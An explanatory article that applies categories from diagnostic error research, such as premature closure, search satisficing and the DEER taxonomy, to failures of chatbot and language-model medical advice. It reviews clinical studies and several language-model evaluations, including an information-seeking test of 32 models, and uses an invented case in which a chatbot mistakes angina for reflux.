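# Failures of AI advice in high-stakes domains, classified with the categories of diagnostic error research

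## How research on diagnostic error classifies mistakes

A diagnostic error is a missed, wrong or delayed diagnosis. The judgement comes afterwards, once a further test, an operation, an autopsy or the course of the illness has shown what the patient had. Medical researchers have collected such errors for decades and developed several ways to classify them. People now also take their symptoms to chatbots, and some of the advice they get is wrong or leaves out something they needed. The clinical terms can also describe these failures, provided they keep their clinical meanings.

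### What counts as an error

The three-part wording comes from *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (Graber and colleagues, 2005), which calls a diagnosis delayed if enough information to make it existed earlier, wrong if the clinician made another diagnosis first, and missed if nobody ever made a diagnosis. *Diagnostic Error in Medicine* (Schiff, Hasan and colleagues, 2009) adds the condition that a mistake in the diagnostic process must have led to the bad result. *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015), by a committee of the US National Academies, instead defines error only by what reached the patient. Under its definition, an error occurs if the patient did not get an accurate and timely explanation of the health problem, or if nobody communicated that explanation to the patient.

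The disagreement matters because a diagnosis can be right even when the process failed, or wrong even when the process was sound. If a radiologist overlooks a spot on a chest X-ray but the family doctor catches it, the patient still gets the right diagnosis. The National Academies committee calls this a near miss. Careful doctors can also get a diagnosis wrong because the disease shows itself in a very unusual way. A chatbot that names the right illness without having asked the most important question is also a near miss, and a score based only on correct answers would not reveal the failure.

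All of these definitions leave out overdiagnosis, the correct diagnosis of a disease that would never have troubled the patient.

### How researchers find errors

Autopsies provide the strongest evidence of diagnostic error, since a pathologist can compare the body with the diagnosis in the notes. In the research the National Academies reviewed, about 10 percent of autopsies found an error that might have affected the outcome, and about 25 percent found a major error of some kind. Puzzling deaths are more likely to lead to an autopsy, which raises those rates. One estimate for all deaths in US hospitals is lower, with a major diagnosis undetected in 8.4 percent, or about 71,400 people a year. Autopsies also reveal nothing about patients who survived, and they have become rare. In 1994, the last year with national data, fewer than 6 percent of non-forensic deaths in the United States led to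 one.

Record review can find diagnostic errors in living patients. Clinicians read a patient's chart in order and look for a point at which someone could have made the diagnosis but did not. Marx, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*, did this for 347 patients in five Swiss hospitals. Two internists scored every chart on a 13-item form. The study found at least one error in 52 patients (15 percent), 43 of whom came to some harm. But the two reviewers had initially disagreed on 32 of these 52 cases, which were classified as errors only after discussion with senior colleagues. They had disagreed on 48 charts in total. Record review is also limited because doctors seldom write down their reasoning.

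Malpractice claims contain a lot of detail about errors. *Diagnosing Diagnosis Errors*, by Schiff, Kim and colleagues, cites two studies of claims in which diagnostic errors were more common than medication errors, at 26 percent versus 12 percent in one and 32 percent versus 8 percent in the other. Much of what researchers know about organisational causes also comes from closed claims, according to *Diagnostic Errors* (2019), a primer from PSNet, the US government's patient safety site. But claims are a poor sample because they are not random, they reach reviewers months or years late, and nondisclosure agreements seal many of them.

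Experimenters who want control use vignettes, short written cases with a known answer. Alajaji, Saleh and colleagues (2022), in *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning*, gave vignettes to hospital residents and interrupted some of them partway, first with puzzles and later with realistic requests from colleagues. They found no effect on accuracy in three experiments. One vignette describes a 32-year-old woman with weak muscles, weight loss and sweating, and already includes her pulse, reflexes and potassium level, so it tests how a doctor interprets facts that someone else has gathered. Braun, Zwaan and colleagues (2017), in *Diagnostic errors by medical students*, came closer to real practice. They let 88 students choose which parts of the history, examination and test results to open, and logged the choices. In one case the patient had myocarditis, an inflammation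 of the heart muscle, and only the echocardiogram could settle the diagnosis. Of the 28 students who got that case wrong, 19 had missed an important piece of information.

### How much harm diagnostic errors do

In 2015 the National Academies committee decided that the evidence could not support a national figure. *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA* (Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues, 2023) later estimated that 795,000 Americans die or become permanently disabled each year because someone missed a dangerous disease or diagnosed it late.

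Nobody counted these people one by one. The calculation starts with the number of Americans who get each of 15 dangerous diseases in a year, taken from hospital discharges and cancer registries. It multiplies that number by the share of cases that doctors miss or catch late, and separately by the share that end in serious harm as a result. For stroke there are about 952,000 cases a year. Doctors initially miss 17.5 percent of them, about 166,000, and 9.8 percent of all stroke patients, about 94,000, suffer serious harm from the error. Newman-Toker and colleagues then added the remaining vascular events, infections and cancers, for which they borrowed the average error rate of the named diseases, and reached 603,000. Earlier clinical studies had attributed 75.8 percent of all serious harms to these three groups of disease, so the last step is a division:

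603,000 ÷ 0.758 ≈ 795,000

Deaths make up roughly 371,000 of the total and disabilities 424,000.

The plausible range is 598,000 to 1,023,000, and counting cases in the hospital data more strictly lowers the estimate to 549,000. The harm rates have the weakest support, because they come from five studies with 1,216 errors in total, adjusted with severity weights from malpractice claims. The total also implies that misdiagnosis plays a part in 14.1 percent of all US deaths. That is well above the 8.4 percent from hospital autopsies, although Newman-Toker and colleagues expected the hospital figure to be the lower of the two. The harm very likely reaches hundreds of thousands of cases, but the exact figure is uncertain. The risk for any single visit to a doctor is under 0.1 percent, because Americans make more than a billion visits a year.

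### Sorting errors by cause

Graber and colleagues studied 100 diagnostic errors involving internists, found through autopsies, quality reviews and voluntary reports. They traced the causes using records and, where possible, interviews. Ninety of the patients were injured, including 33 who died. The causes fell into three groups. No-fault causes are outside anyone's control, such as a disease with atypical symptoms or a patient who gives misleading information. System causes include poor communication, inefficient procedures and faulty equipment. Cognitive causes are problems with the clinician's knowledge or reasoning.

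Seven of the 100 cases were purely no-fault. System factors contributed to 65 cases and cognitive factors to 74, and most errors had more than one cause. Alajaji and colleagues report from the same study that 19 percent of cases involved only system factors and 28 percent only cognitive factors, which leaves 46 cases with both. Excluding the no-fault cases, each error had an average of 5.9 contributing factors.

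Graber and colleagues divided the cognitive group into faulty knowledge (the doctor does not know the disease or what its signs mean), faulty data gathering (the doctor does not collect a fact that the case requires) and faulty synthesis (the doctor has the facts but combines them wrongly). Faulty synthesis was the most common of the three, and faulty knowledge was uncommon. The most common single cause was premature closure, which means committing to an answer before the evidence is sufficient.

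That last finding may depend on who is studied and how much the investigators can see. When Braun and colleagues applied the same categories to 304 wrong diagnoses by medical students, inadequate knowledge or skills explained about two in five, and premature closure one in ten. Some of the difference is expected, because students know less than internists. But the students also had to explain every answer in writing. Braun and colleagues suggest that gaps in knowledge may have been hard to see in the material Graber's study used, and that some of them may have been classified as premature closure.

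### Sorting errors by place: the DEER taxonomy

Medication safety researchers classify mistakes by the step at which they happened: prescribing, transcribing, dispensing, administering or monitoring. Schiff, Kim and colleagues applied the same approach to diagnosis. Their scheme, known as DEER after the Diagnostic Error Evaluation and Research project, divides diagnosis into seven steps and lists the failures for each.

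| Step | What can go wrong there |
|---|---|
| 1. Access and presentation | The patient comes late or cannot get care |
| 2. History | The clinician does not obtain a critical fact, misinterprets it, weighs it badly or does not follow it up |
| 3. Physical examination | The clinician does not obtain a critical finding, misinterprets it, weighs it badly or does not follow it up |
| 4. Tests | Nobody orders or performs the test, or someone orders the wrong one; the laboratory mixes up a sample or misreads it; the result arrives late, or the clinician misinterprets it or does not act on it |
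| 5. Assessment | The clinician does not consider the right diagnosis, gives it too little weight, gives a competing one too much, or misjudges urgency or complications |
| 6. Referral | The referral comes late or never; the specialist errs; the specialist's opinion does not get back |
| 7. Follow-up | Nobody rechecks the patient in time or arranges close monitoring |

The *Diagnosis Error Evaluation and Research (DEER) Taxonomy* (2023), from the Betsy Lehman Center, a patient safety centre in Boston, expands the scheme slightly by adding failures to pass findings from one provider to another. The original scheme already included urgency because, according to Schiff and colleagues, an exact diagnosis often matters less than a correct judgement of how urgent the illness is.

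In the 2009 study, Schiff and colleagues asked physicians to describe errors they had made or seen, and coded 583 of them. They gave each case one primary code, for the step that had contributed most. Testing accounted for 44 percent of cases, assessment for 32, and history and physical examination for 10 each. The most frequent failure was not considering the right diagnosis, at 19 percent. In the Swiss charts, Marx and colleagues found the same failure in 77 percent of patients with an error. The first study used physicians' memories and the second used hospital records, but the counting rule must explain a good part of the gap, because Marx and colleagues recorded every failure they found, an average of 6.7 per error. A table of the most common failures should therefore state its coding rule.

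Coders do not always agree on where an error occurred. Two investigators independently coded 60 of the 583 cases and reached a kappa of 0.58, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

### Sorting errors by thinking bias

A different tradition starts from psychology. Doctors, like everyone else, rely on heuristics, rules of thumb that are quick and usually right. Croskerry (2003), in *The importance of cognitive errors in diagnosis and strategies to minimize them*, argued that a critical subset of diagnostic errors comes from failed heuristics, biases and failures of perception, and gathered them under the name "cognitive dispositions to respond". The entries that recur most in later teaching lists, besides premature closure, are these:

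- Anchoring is holding to an early impression that later evidence should have changed. In an example from PSNet, clinicians dismissed repeated positive blood cultures as contamination, and the patient turned out to have endocarditis, an infection of the heart's inner lining.
- Search satisficing is ending the search for information once one plausible explanation has turned up.
- Confirmation bias is looking for evidence that supports the favoured diagnosis and neglecting evidence that could refute it.
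- Availability bias is giving too much weight to a diagnosis that comes easily to mind, perhaps because of a dramatic recent case.
- Framing bias is letting the wording or the setting steer the judgement. Clinicians treated a patient with an opioid problem and abdominal pain for withdrawal; the patient had a perforated bowel.
- Base-rate neglect is ignoring how common a disease is. Say one person in 1,000 has it, and a test catches every case but also gives a false alarm in 5 percent of healthy people. Among 1,000 people there will be one true positive and about 50 false ones, so a positive result means roughly a 2 percent chance of disease.

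PSNet treats anchoring and premature closure as the same error, while the Betsy Lehman Center's *Cognitive Errors Taxonomy* (2023) lists them separately. Separating them is more useful, because only anchoring requires later evidence that the clinician discounts. Researchers dispute whether any of these labels describes a cause of error.

### What a chatbot lacks

A language model is a computer program that produces text. Its developers train it on an enormous body of writing to predict what comes next, then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. A chatbot lets users converse with a language model, and its replies depend on that training and on whatever the conversation contains, including any files or search results. A doctor can observe and examine a patient, order tests such as an electrocardiogram, and arrange a return visit. A chatbot cannot physically examine anyone,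 and it has no test results unless the user or a linked record supplies them. It can ask questions but may not do so, and the user may leave without answering. Often there is no later contact, so if the advice was wrong, quite possibly nobody who could correct it will find out. In DEER's terms, a chatbot cannot perform the physical examination, can only recommend tests and referrals, and can follow up only if the user returns.

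### One error, several labels

In an invented case, a man of 58 tells a chatbot that he has had a burning discomfort in his chest for two weeks and asks what he can take for it. He does not mention that it comes on when he climbs stairs, because this does not seem important to him. The reply suggests acid reflux as the cause and recommends an antacid and smaller evening meals. It contains no questions and no advice about when to see a doctor. Three weeks later, a doctor asks him what brings the discomfort on, and tests show narrowed coronary arteries. The man has angina, which is pain that occurs when the heart muscle gets too little blood.

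By cause, faulty data gathering fits this error better than the no-fault category, because although the patient left out the decisive fact, a single question would probably have brought it out. Faulty synthesis, in the form of premature closure, also fits, because burning chest discomfort in a 58-year-old man is not enough to conclude that he has reflux, even without the detail about the stairs. Faulty knowledge is easier to check in a model than it usually is in a doctor, since someone can give the same model the full story and see whether it mentions angina. If it does, the model had the knowledge but did not use it in the conversation. There may also be a system cause, if the company that runs the chatbot built in no standard questions for chest pain.

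When the failures are classified by place, the first is in the history, where nobody obtained a critical fact. The assessment contains two more, because the reply neither raises angina as a possible cause nor treats the complaint as possibly urgent. No one recommends an electrocardiogram, which is a testing failure, and no one arranges or suggests a recheck. A coder allowed only one primary code would probably choose history, and the count would omit the other four failures.

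Of the cognitive biases, search satisficing fits the reply well, since the AI stopped looking once it had reflux as a plausible explanation. Framing may have contributed, because "burning" is the word people use for heartburn and the man had asked for something to take. Anchoring does not apply, because no later evidence arrived that should have changed the first impression.

Small changes to the case would change the error's classification. If the man had mentioned the stairs in his first message and received the same reply, the model would have had the critical fact, and the error would be in how it weighed that fact. If he had mentioned them in a second message and the chatbot had kept recommending antacids, the error would be anchoring.

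## When a category from medicine also fits a language model

Search satisficing fairly describes the reply that attributed the man's angina to acid reflux. It is less clear whether the label explains the error, and medical researchers have argued for years about whether such labels explain doctors' errors.

### Do biases cause diagnostic errors?

Croskerry, an emergency physician, regards biases as causes of error that training can counter. The theory behind this view distinguishes fast thinking, which recognises patterns, from slow thinking, which works through the evidence. *Teaching Critical Thinking* (Royce, Hayes and Schwartzstein, 2019) describes a patient who becomes short of breath after an operation. Surgery raises the risk of blood clots, so the doctor concludes that a clot has reached the lungs and misses the real problem, fluid in the lungs. A doctor who has learned about premature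 closure might notice that they have considered only one diagnosis, and reassess the patient.

Royce and colleagues' main evidence is an analysis of more than 23,000 malpractice claims in Massachusetts. A fifth of the claims concerned diagnosis, and 73 percent of those involved an identifiable lapse in reasoning. Only 3 percent of all claims were due to a lack of knowledge. They argue that the doctor usually knew the disease but did not think of it. The 73 and 3 percent figures have different bases, though. If all the knowledge failures were diagnostic, they would make up 15 percent of the diagnostic claims, which is still a minority.

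The usual view in medical teaching is still that errors come largely from cognition and not from missing knowledge. Ginsburg (2025) teaches this in *Cognitive Errors and Debiasing*, a lecture for new emergency doctors. Cunningham, Cook and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying cognitive bias in the diagnostic process for frontline clinicians and educators*, match 21 biases with everyday idioms to make them easier to remember. They also concede that a decade of growing attention to bias has not brought a matching fall in errors.

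Geoff Norman, who studies clinical reasoning at McMaster University, thinks the usual account of premature closure gets the order of events wrong. On that account, a doctor reaches the wrong diagnosis by failing to order the right test. Norman (2014), in *The Bias in researching cognitive bias*, argues that the doctor didn't order the test because they already had the wrong diagnosis in mind. He adds that this may have nothing to do with bias, since the doctor may have known too little about the right disease.

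Norman also objects that researchers look for biases in cases that ended badly. Nobody knows how many they would find in the charts of correctly diagnosed patients, where the same mental shortcuts would count as useful heuristics. *Clarifying the muddle* (Amoretti and Lalumera, 2026) gives an example. A patient has pain in the lower right abdomen, nausea and vomiting, and the doctor diagnoses appendicitis because the case matches the textbook picture. Judging by resemblance is on every list of biases, but here it gets the patient to surgery sooner.

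Experience poses a problem for both sides. Doctors rely more on fast thinking as they gain experience, so Norman argues that experts should do worse than beginners if fast thinking is the main source of error. Royce and colleagues cite a study by Krupat and colleagues, who gave physicians, residents and students four cases in which contradictory information arrived halfway through. The three groups were about equally accurate, and the more experienced doctors tended to keep their first impression. Although the study used only four cases, its result is hard to reconcile with the view that knowledge alone protects against error.

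Henk Schmidt and Sílvia Mamede, of Erasmus University Rotterdam, are closer to Norman's view. They hold that misleading information causes errors in doctors who do not know which findings distinguish similar diseases. In practice, the two views differ on whether to teach doctors to recognise biases or to tell similar diseases apart. Trials of bias training have had mixed results.

### An experiment with a distracting finding

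Mamede developed a controlled way to study these errors. The experimenter takes a vignette and adds a salient distracting finding, a prominent detail that points to a plausible but wrong diagnosis. Comparing answers with and without the detail shows how much it misleads people.

In *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) used this method with 58 fourth-year medical students in the United Arab Emirates. Each student diagnosed 12 vignettes. Four had no distracting finding, four had one at the beginning and four had one at the end. In one case, a 45-year-old lawyer has persistent pain in the upper abdomen. His drinking, the examination and the blood tests point to cirrhosis (scarring of the liver). The distracting finding is an operation for prostate cancer five years ago, which suggests that the cancer has come back.

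The history, physical examination and laboratory results appeared on separate screens, and the software recorded how long each student spent on each. Two experts scored the answers, giving half a point for a partly correct diagnosis.

| Distracting finding | Average accuracy | Share of answers naming the distracting diagnosis | Seconds per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.490 |
| At the beginning | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.436 |
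| At the end | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.463 |

The distracting finding clearly did harm in both positions. When it came early, the students also read faster, spending 16 percent less time per word on the physical examination than they did without it. Al Essa and colleagues take this as a sign of premature closure, in which the students settled on a diagnosis and gave the rest of the case less attention. They believe they were the first to measure premature closure directly. They do not consider it a bias in itself, because it follows from confidence in an early wrong idea that the misleading information produces.

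The reading times are weaker evidence than this suggests. With a late distracting finding, the average time fell exactly halfway between the other two, so the data give little reason to single out the early position. Al Essa and colleagues acknowledge that students might also read faster because they are only looking for confirmation. The instructions may also have contributed, since students were asked to work as quickly as possible and told that a first impression is often correct.

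Norman (2026), in *The stories the data can tell*, a commentary on the experiment, offers an explanation that doesn't involve bias. To the person reading the case, the distracting finding is one more clinical fact, and a rational reader should take it into account. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability, gives how much the finding should change the odds of one diagnosis against another. The new odds equal the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how often the finding occurs in the first disease divided by how often it occurs in the second.

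Suppose that without the cancer operation, the evidence makes cirrhosis 20 times as likely as a return of the cancer. If those are the only two possibilities, cirrhosis has a probability of 95 percent. Suppose also that such an operation is ten times as common in patients whose cancer has returned as in patients with cirrhosis. (Both figures are invented.) The new odds are

20 × 1/10 = 2

so cirrhosis is now only twice as likely, with a probability of 67 percent. The estimate has moved a long way towards the wrong diagnosis, and every step was correct. Norman reports that using AI to model a Bayesian diagnosis of the cirrhosis case confirmed the expected shift.

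In this calculation, however, cirrhosis is still the better answer. Moving towards the distracting diagnosis is a mistake only if the reader moves further than the new fact justifies, and Norman's check on a single case cannot show how far the students should have moved in all twelve. The students' average accuracy was also just 0.27 without a distraction. Many probably did not know the diseases well enough, as Norman and Schmidt would both expect.

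The position of the finding is a cleaner test of whether readers update rationally. A perfect Bayesian reader would give the same answer whether the operation appeared in the first line or the last, because multiplication gives the same result in any order, so an order effect would be hard to explain as rational updating. The students did score lower when the distracting finding came early, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The experiment shows that a misleading detail can lead students to the diagnosis it suggests, but it doesn't settle whether the detail's position matters.

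### Do experts agree on which bias they see?

If biases are real features of a doctor's reasoning, people who know these biases well should be able to recognise them. Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017), in *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, asked 37 physicians to read eight cases and choose from a list the biases that were present. The outcome implied a correct diagnosis in half of the cases and a wrong one in the other half.

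The physicians' agreement on individual biases was close to chance, with kappa ranging from 0.000 to 0.044. They reported an average of 1.75 biases when the diagnosis seemed correct and 3.45 when it seemed wrong. This is hindsight bias, and it affects anyone who labels an error after learning that it was an error. *A Resident Morbidity and Mortality Conference Curriculum* describes a course in which 24 residents analysed their own cases and found an average of 3.7 biases per case. Eleven of them also named gaps in their knowledge.

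The test was demanding because the vignettes were ambiguous, although Zwaan and colleagues had recruited members of the Society to Improve Diagnosis in Medicine, who presumably knew the terms. The labels also overlap. Cunningham and colleagues treat anchoring as a form of confirmation bias, so two readers could notice the same thing in a case and name it differently.

Even so, agreement on bias labels was far lower than agreement among the DEER coders, who reached a kappa of 0.58. The DEER coders had to decide which step of the diagnosis went wrong. The case description often shows whether someone took a history or ordered a test, but a bias label requires a judgement about what the doctor was thinking.

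### Labelling a model's written reasoning

Unlike most doctors, a language model will write out its reasoning whenever someone asks, and readers may be tempted to label the biases in that text.

Kenaston, Ayub and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive bias in LLM reasoning compromises interpretation of clinical oncology notes*, classified errors in the clinical reasoning of GPT-4, an early OpenAI model. They gave it notes on 40 patients with breast or pancreatic cancer, asked it questions about the notes, and told it to think step by step. Two annotators looked for where each answer first departed from sound clinical reasoning. The researchers used these departures to build a taxonomy with nine specific types of error, including anchoring bias, confirmation bias, premature closure and "stark omission" (ignoring information needed for the answer). They then applied the taxonomy to 822 answers about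 24 notes on prostate cancer.

GPT-4 made errors in 23.1 percent of its answers across both sets of notes. Agreement between annotators was much higher than in Zwaan's study, with a kappa of at least 0.85 at every level of the taxonomy, probably because Kenaston and colleagues wrote a rubric with a specific question for each label. For anchoring bias, the annotators asked whether an inaccurate step was due to emphasis on a single piece of information. For confirmation bias, they asked whether the model had skipped checking that the information was appropriate for the answer.

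Those questions are easier to answer than "was the doctor biased?", but they change the meaning of the terms. Under the rubric, a model can count as anchoring even when it received all its information at once and had no later evidence to discount. High agreement shows that two people can apply the rubric consistently, but not that GPT-4 made the same kind of mistake as an anchored doctor.

The labels were still useful. Clinicians who did not know which answers contained errors rated 487 of the model's recommendations for their likely effect on the patient. They gave lower ratings to recommendations with reasoning errors. Anchoring bias, confirmation bias and stark omission were especially common among the potentially harmful recommendations. However, AI judges assigned the labels poorly. On answers the annotators had marked as wrong, three models chose the right category only 25 to 35 percent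 of the time. When Kenaston and colleagues asked about each type of error separately, the range was 28 to 44 percent.

*Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes* (Diyasena, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) classifies the errors of a much stronger model, though one no longer among the strongest. GPT-5.2 answered 193 multiple-choice questions from a sample paper for a British postgraduate medical exam, three times each in its fast "Instant" mode and three times each in its slower "Thinking" mode. It got 94.8 percent right in Instant mode and 97.2 percent in Thinking mode, which left 46 wrong answers in total. Two reviewers gave each wrong answer one primary label without knowing which mode had produced it, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.78.

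The most common label, with 12 errors, was "input-conflicting hallucination", meaning the answer contradicts or misreads the question. Availability bias came next with 11. Premature closure accounted for three errors, all from the same question, and anchoring for one. With so few errors, the proportions could easily differ on another exam.

Some of the definitions also depend on information that reviewers cannot see. Diyasena and colleagues define availability bias as overestimating a diagnosis because it is familiar or probably over-represented in the model's training data. The reviewers had no access to the training data, so they could see that the model had chosen the wrong disease but could only guess why. In the example of premature closure, a model reads that a patient has fatigue and anaemia, chooses iron deficiency after the opening sentence, and stops before it reaches the signs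 of bowel cancer. A student could make this mistake, but a language model processes the whole question before it produces the first word of its answer, so it cannot stop reading halfway. It can give the later details too little weight, which is a different failure.

A more general problem with labelling written reasoning is that, as Diyasena and colleagues note, the explanation a user sees may not reliably reflect the process that produced the answer. A model might give a diagnosis because of one phrase in the question and then justify it with other facts. A reviewer would label the justification without knowing that the phrase had led to the diagnosis.

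These labels can support claims about the text of a reply. A reviewer can establish that a reply recommends a blood thinner and ignores the bleeding mentioned in the question. Reviewers can also count how often this happens with real patient notes, which helps in judging how safe the model is, but they need an experiment to find out why it happens.

### Changing one detail of a case

The alternative is to compare the model's answers instead of its explanations. *Decision making biases in the allied health professions*, a review of research on human clinicians, describes the basic design. Researchers write two versions of a case that differ in one respect, such as the order or wording of the information, and give each version to a different group. If the groups decide differently, the difference between the versions is the likely cause.

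Comparing answers to two versions of a case is easier with a model than with people. Al Essa and colleagues could show each student only one version, because students would have remembered the first when they saw the second. A model can receive both versions in separate conversations, as long as nothing carries over between them. Researchers should run each version many times, because a model may answer the same question differently each time, as GPT-5.2 sometimes did.

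The man with the burning chest discomfort would make a good test case. In one version, he mentions in his first message that it comes on when he climbs stairs. In the other, he mentions this only after the model has suggested acid reflux. Both conversations end up containing the same facts about him. If the model recommends an antacid much more often in the second version, its early suggestion has influenced its later advice, regardless of the explanation in its answer.

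Researchers have already run similar experiments. According to Diyasena and colleagues, Schmidgall and colleagues found that models could become less accurate when medical questions contained features meant to induce a bias, and Wang and Redelmeier found human-like biases in models' medical recommendations, some of them stronger than in clinicians. Schmidt has compared ChatGPT with hospital residents on misleading cases.

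Both of Norman's objections also apply to language models. In 2014 Norman pointed out that a case designed to cause an error shows that people can make it, but not how often they make it with ordinary patients. The same is true of a model, which is one reason to keep counting errors in real notes. As Norman argued in 2026, a model that changes its answer after receiving a relevant fact may be doing what it should. Experimenters can avoid this problem by changing something that shouldn't affect the answer, such as the order of the facts.

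### Four tests and three verdicts

Four tests can show whether a clinical category also describes a failure of language models.

1. Definition. It must be possible to define the behaviour without reference to thoughts, using only what the model was given, what it wrote and what it left out. The definition must also keep the clinical meaning. "Names one diagnosis although a fact needed to choose between two is missing" is acceptable. "Was too confident to look further" is not.
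2. Controlled change. Changing one feature of a case must make the behaviour more or less frequent over repeated runs. If the change also affects what the right answer is, the experimenters must know how much the model's answer should move.
3. Agreement. Raters must identify the behaviour independently and reach much the same result. They should work from a written definition, without knowing how the case turned out. The kappa of 0.58 for the DEER codes is a reasonable minimum.
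4. Remedy. A measure that reduces the failure in clinicians must also reduce it in models. If the measure does not work for clinicians either, the test says little about models.

Availability bias passes the definition test only if its definition describes the model's answer rather than the cause of that answer. Diyasena and colleagues illustrate the bias with a young woman who has a mobile lump in her breast. The model answers breast cancer, although a harmless growth called a fibroadenoma is far more common at her age. Reviewers cannot observe whether the model "chooses cancer because the training data contain so much about it." The definition could instead describe the answer alone: "names a rare disease as most likely when a much more common one fits the facts at least as well." Researchers could then vary the woman's age and see whether the model's answer changes with the probabilities.

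A category carries over if it passes all four tests. It carries over in part if it passes the definition test and one or two of the other three. Otherwise, it does not carry over. A test that nobody has run does not count as a pass, so new experiments can improve a verdict.

These standards are stricter than those used in medicine. Zwaan's results suggest that the bias labels on that list would fail the agreement test even for doctors. If a label also fails it for language models, the label itself may be the problem, and the failure is not evidence that models and doctors err in different ways.

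## Missing information that is never asked for, never told or never used

The man with angina got bad advice because the conversation left out one fact, that his discomfort came on when he climbed stairs. Advice can fail to account for a fact because the model never asks for it, the user never mentions it, or the model has it but doesn't use it.

In clinical research, Graber and colleagues classify failing to ask as faulty data gathering, a patient's misleading account as a no-fault cause, and overlooking a known fact as faulty synthesis.

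The angina case suggests how to separate "never asked" from "never told", which are easy to confuse. A failure is "never asked" if an ordinary question would have brought out the fact and the model didn't ask it. "Never told" covers facts that a user withholds or gets wrong when asked, and facts that nobody would think to ask about.

### Contextual error

Doctors sometimes miss facts about a patient's life rather than the disease. AHRQ PSNet (2011), summarising a study by Saul Weiner and colleagues, describes contextual errors as those that come from inattention to the patient's surroundings, behaviour, finances, access to care or social support. Weiner gives an example in UIC Today's *Physicians Perform Poorly When Patients Need Special Care*. A patient's diabetes is out of control, so the doctor follows the treatment protocol and raises the dose of medication. But the plan cannot work because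 the patient has lost their health insurance and can no longer afford the drug.

Weiner's team hired actors to visit 111 internists unannounced, posing as patients. In every visit the actor dropped two hints, one of a medical complication and one of a difficulty in the patient's personal life. Asking about a hint sometimes revealed a real problem and sometimes revealed nothing. The doctors asked about 63 percent of the medical hints and 51 percent of the personal ones. When neither problem was real, they planned care without error in 73 percent of visits. That fell to 38 percent when only the medical problem was real, 22 percent when only the personal one was, and 9 percent when both were.

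Doctors usually had to ask for the missing information to make a sound plan, but some asked, heard the answer and ignored it when planning. Contextual error therefore includes failing to ask for relevant facts and failing to use them. The percentages are not error rates for ordinary practice, because every visit contained an opportunity for this kind of error.

### Models that have to ask

Most medical tests of language models give the model the whole case at once, so they cannot show whether it would have asked for the facts in it. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) describes OncoRounds, a test that withholds most of the case. A haematologist wrote its 20 new cases, nearly all of them blood cancers that had relapsed or resisted treatment. Each case has three rounds: the first outpatient visit,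 the first week on the ward, and the full work-up with genetic results.

The model starts with little more than the patient's age, sex, complaint and vital signs. At each turn it either requests one item, such as a blood count or a biopsy, or commits to a diagnosis, a list of alternatives and a treatment plan. A small OpenAI model, GPT-5 Mini, matches each request to the case file. Five copies of the same model then grade the answers by majority vote. Their grades agreed well with the haematologist's, with a kappa of 0.80, weighted to penalise large disagreements more than small ones.

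Braitsch and colleagues tested 32 models released between December 2024 and February 2026, none of which is still among the strongest. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 68.1 percent, and Llama 3.3 70B lowest, at 40.2 percent. Each score is an average of three parts. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 84.2 percent on diagnosis, 65.1 percent on treatment and 55.2 percent on listing the alternatives, so its overall score understates how well it diagnosed.

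| Round | Requests per case | Available information obtained | Diagnosis correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Outpatient visit | 7.5 | 57% | 49% | 34% | 17% |
| 2. Hospital ward | 4.2 | 57% | 45% | 49% | 7% |
| 3. Full work-up | 1.8 | 26% | 42% | 47% | 12% |

In the last round, the models requested only about a quarter of the available information. They often did not read the genetic results or the response to earlier treatment, although the choice of treatment depends on both.

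Models that obtained more of the available information tended to score higher overall, with a correlation of 0.69. Variation in information gathering was therefore associated with about half of the variation in scores (0.69 squared is 0.48). This does not show that a given model would do better if it asked more, because a more capable model may both ask better questions and reason better about the answers. The number of requests alone is a poor guide. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made 4.3 requests per round and scored 64.8 percent, while GPT-OSS 120B made 5.5 and scored 56.4 percent.

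Braitsch and colleagues conclude that the models' main weakness is a failure to seek information rather than a lack of medical knowledge. OncoRounds does not test this directly, which would mean giving the same models the complete files and measuring how far their scores rise. Some of the lost marks look like gaps in knowledge, because several models had the genetic findings and still named the leukaemia by an outdated classification.

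### Did wrong diagnoses persist?

According to the paper, early errors were much harder to shift than early successes were to lose, with wrong diagnoses persisting at "nearly twice the rate" at which correct ones held. The paper's own counts give a smaller difference. Of 323 first-round diagnoses that were wrong or only partly correct, 212 were still so in round three, which is 65.6 percent. Of 307 correct ones, 151 held, which is 49.2 percent. The ratio is

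65.6 ÷ 49.2 ≈ 1.3

The phrase "nearly twice" would fit a different comparison, because models kept a faulty first diagnosis 1.9 times as often as they corrected it (65.6 versus 34.4 percent).

Even the smaller ratio is hard to interpret, because the grading grew stricter with each round. In one case, "myelodysplastic syndrome", a disorder of the bone marrow, was a fully correct answer in round one. By round three, a fully correct answer had to include a diagnosis of relapsed or treatment-resistant leukaemia, with its subtype, chromosome pattern and risk group. Of the 29 models that were right at first, 26 lost full marks, most of them because they recognised the change to leukaemia but left out some of the required detail. Across all cases, the share of plainly wrong diagnoses was lower in round three than in round one.

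### Search satisficing in the models' reasoning

The fall in requests looks like search satisficing, and Braitsch and colleagues interpret it that way, but there are other possible explanations. By the last round, the record of a case can exceed 10,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model processes), and models use information less reliably in long texts and conversations. The rules of the test may also have discouraged requests that models would otherwise have made. About 41 percent of all requests produced nothing new because they were invalid, came too early or needed rewording, and the program cancelled a case after too many wrong requests. In one case, a model asked for two specific clotting tests and was told it already had the clotting results, although those results did not include the two tests.

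The models' written reasoning might show which explanation is right, and 17 of the 32 models displayed theirs in full. Claude Opus 4.6 read 1,008 of these texts and labelled the errors, using a definition of search satisficing close to the clinical one. It had the highest score in the test, and the texts it labelled included its own. One researcher checked a random sample of 50.

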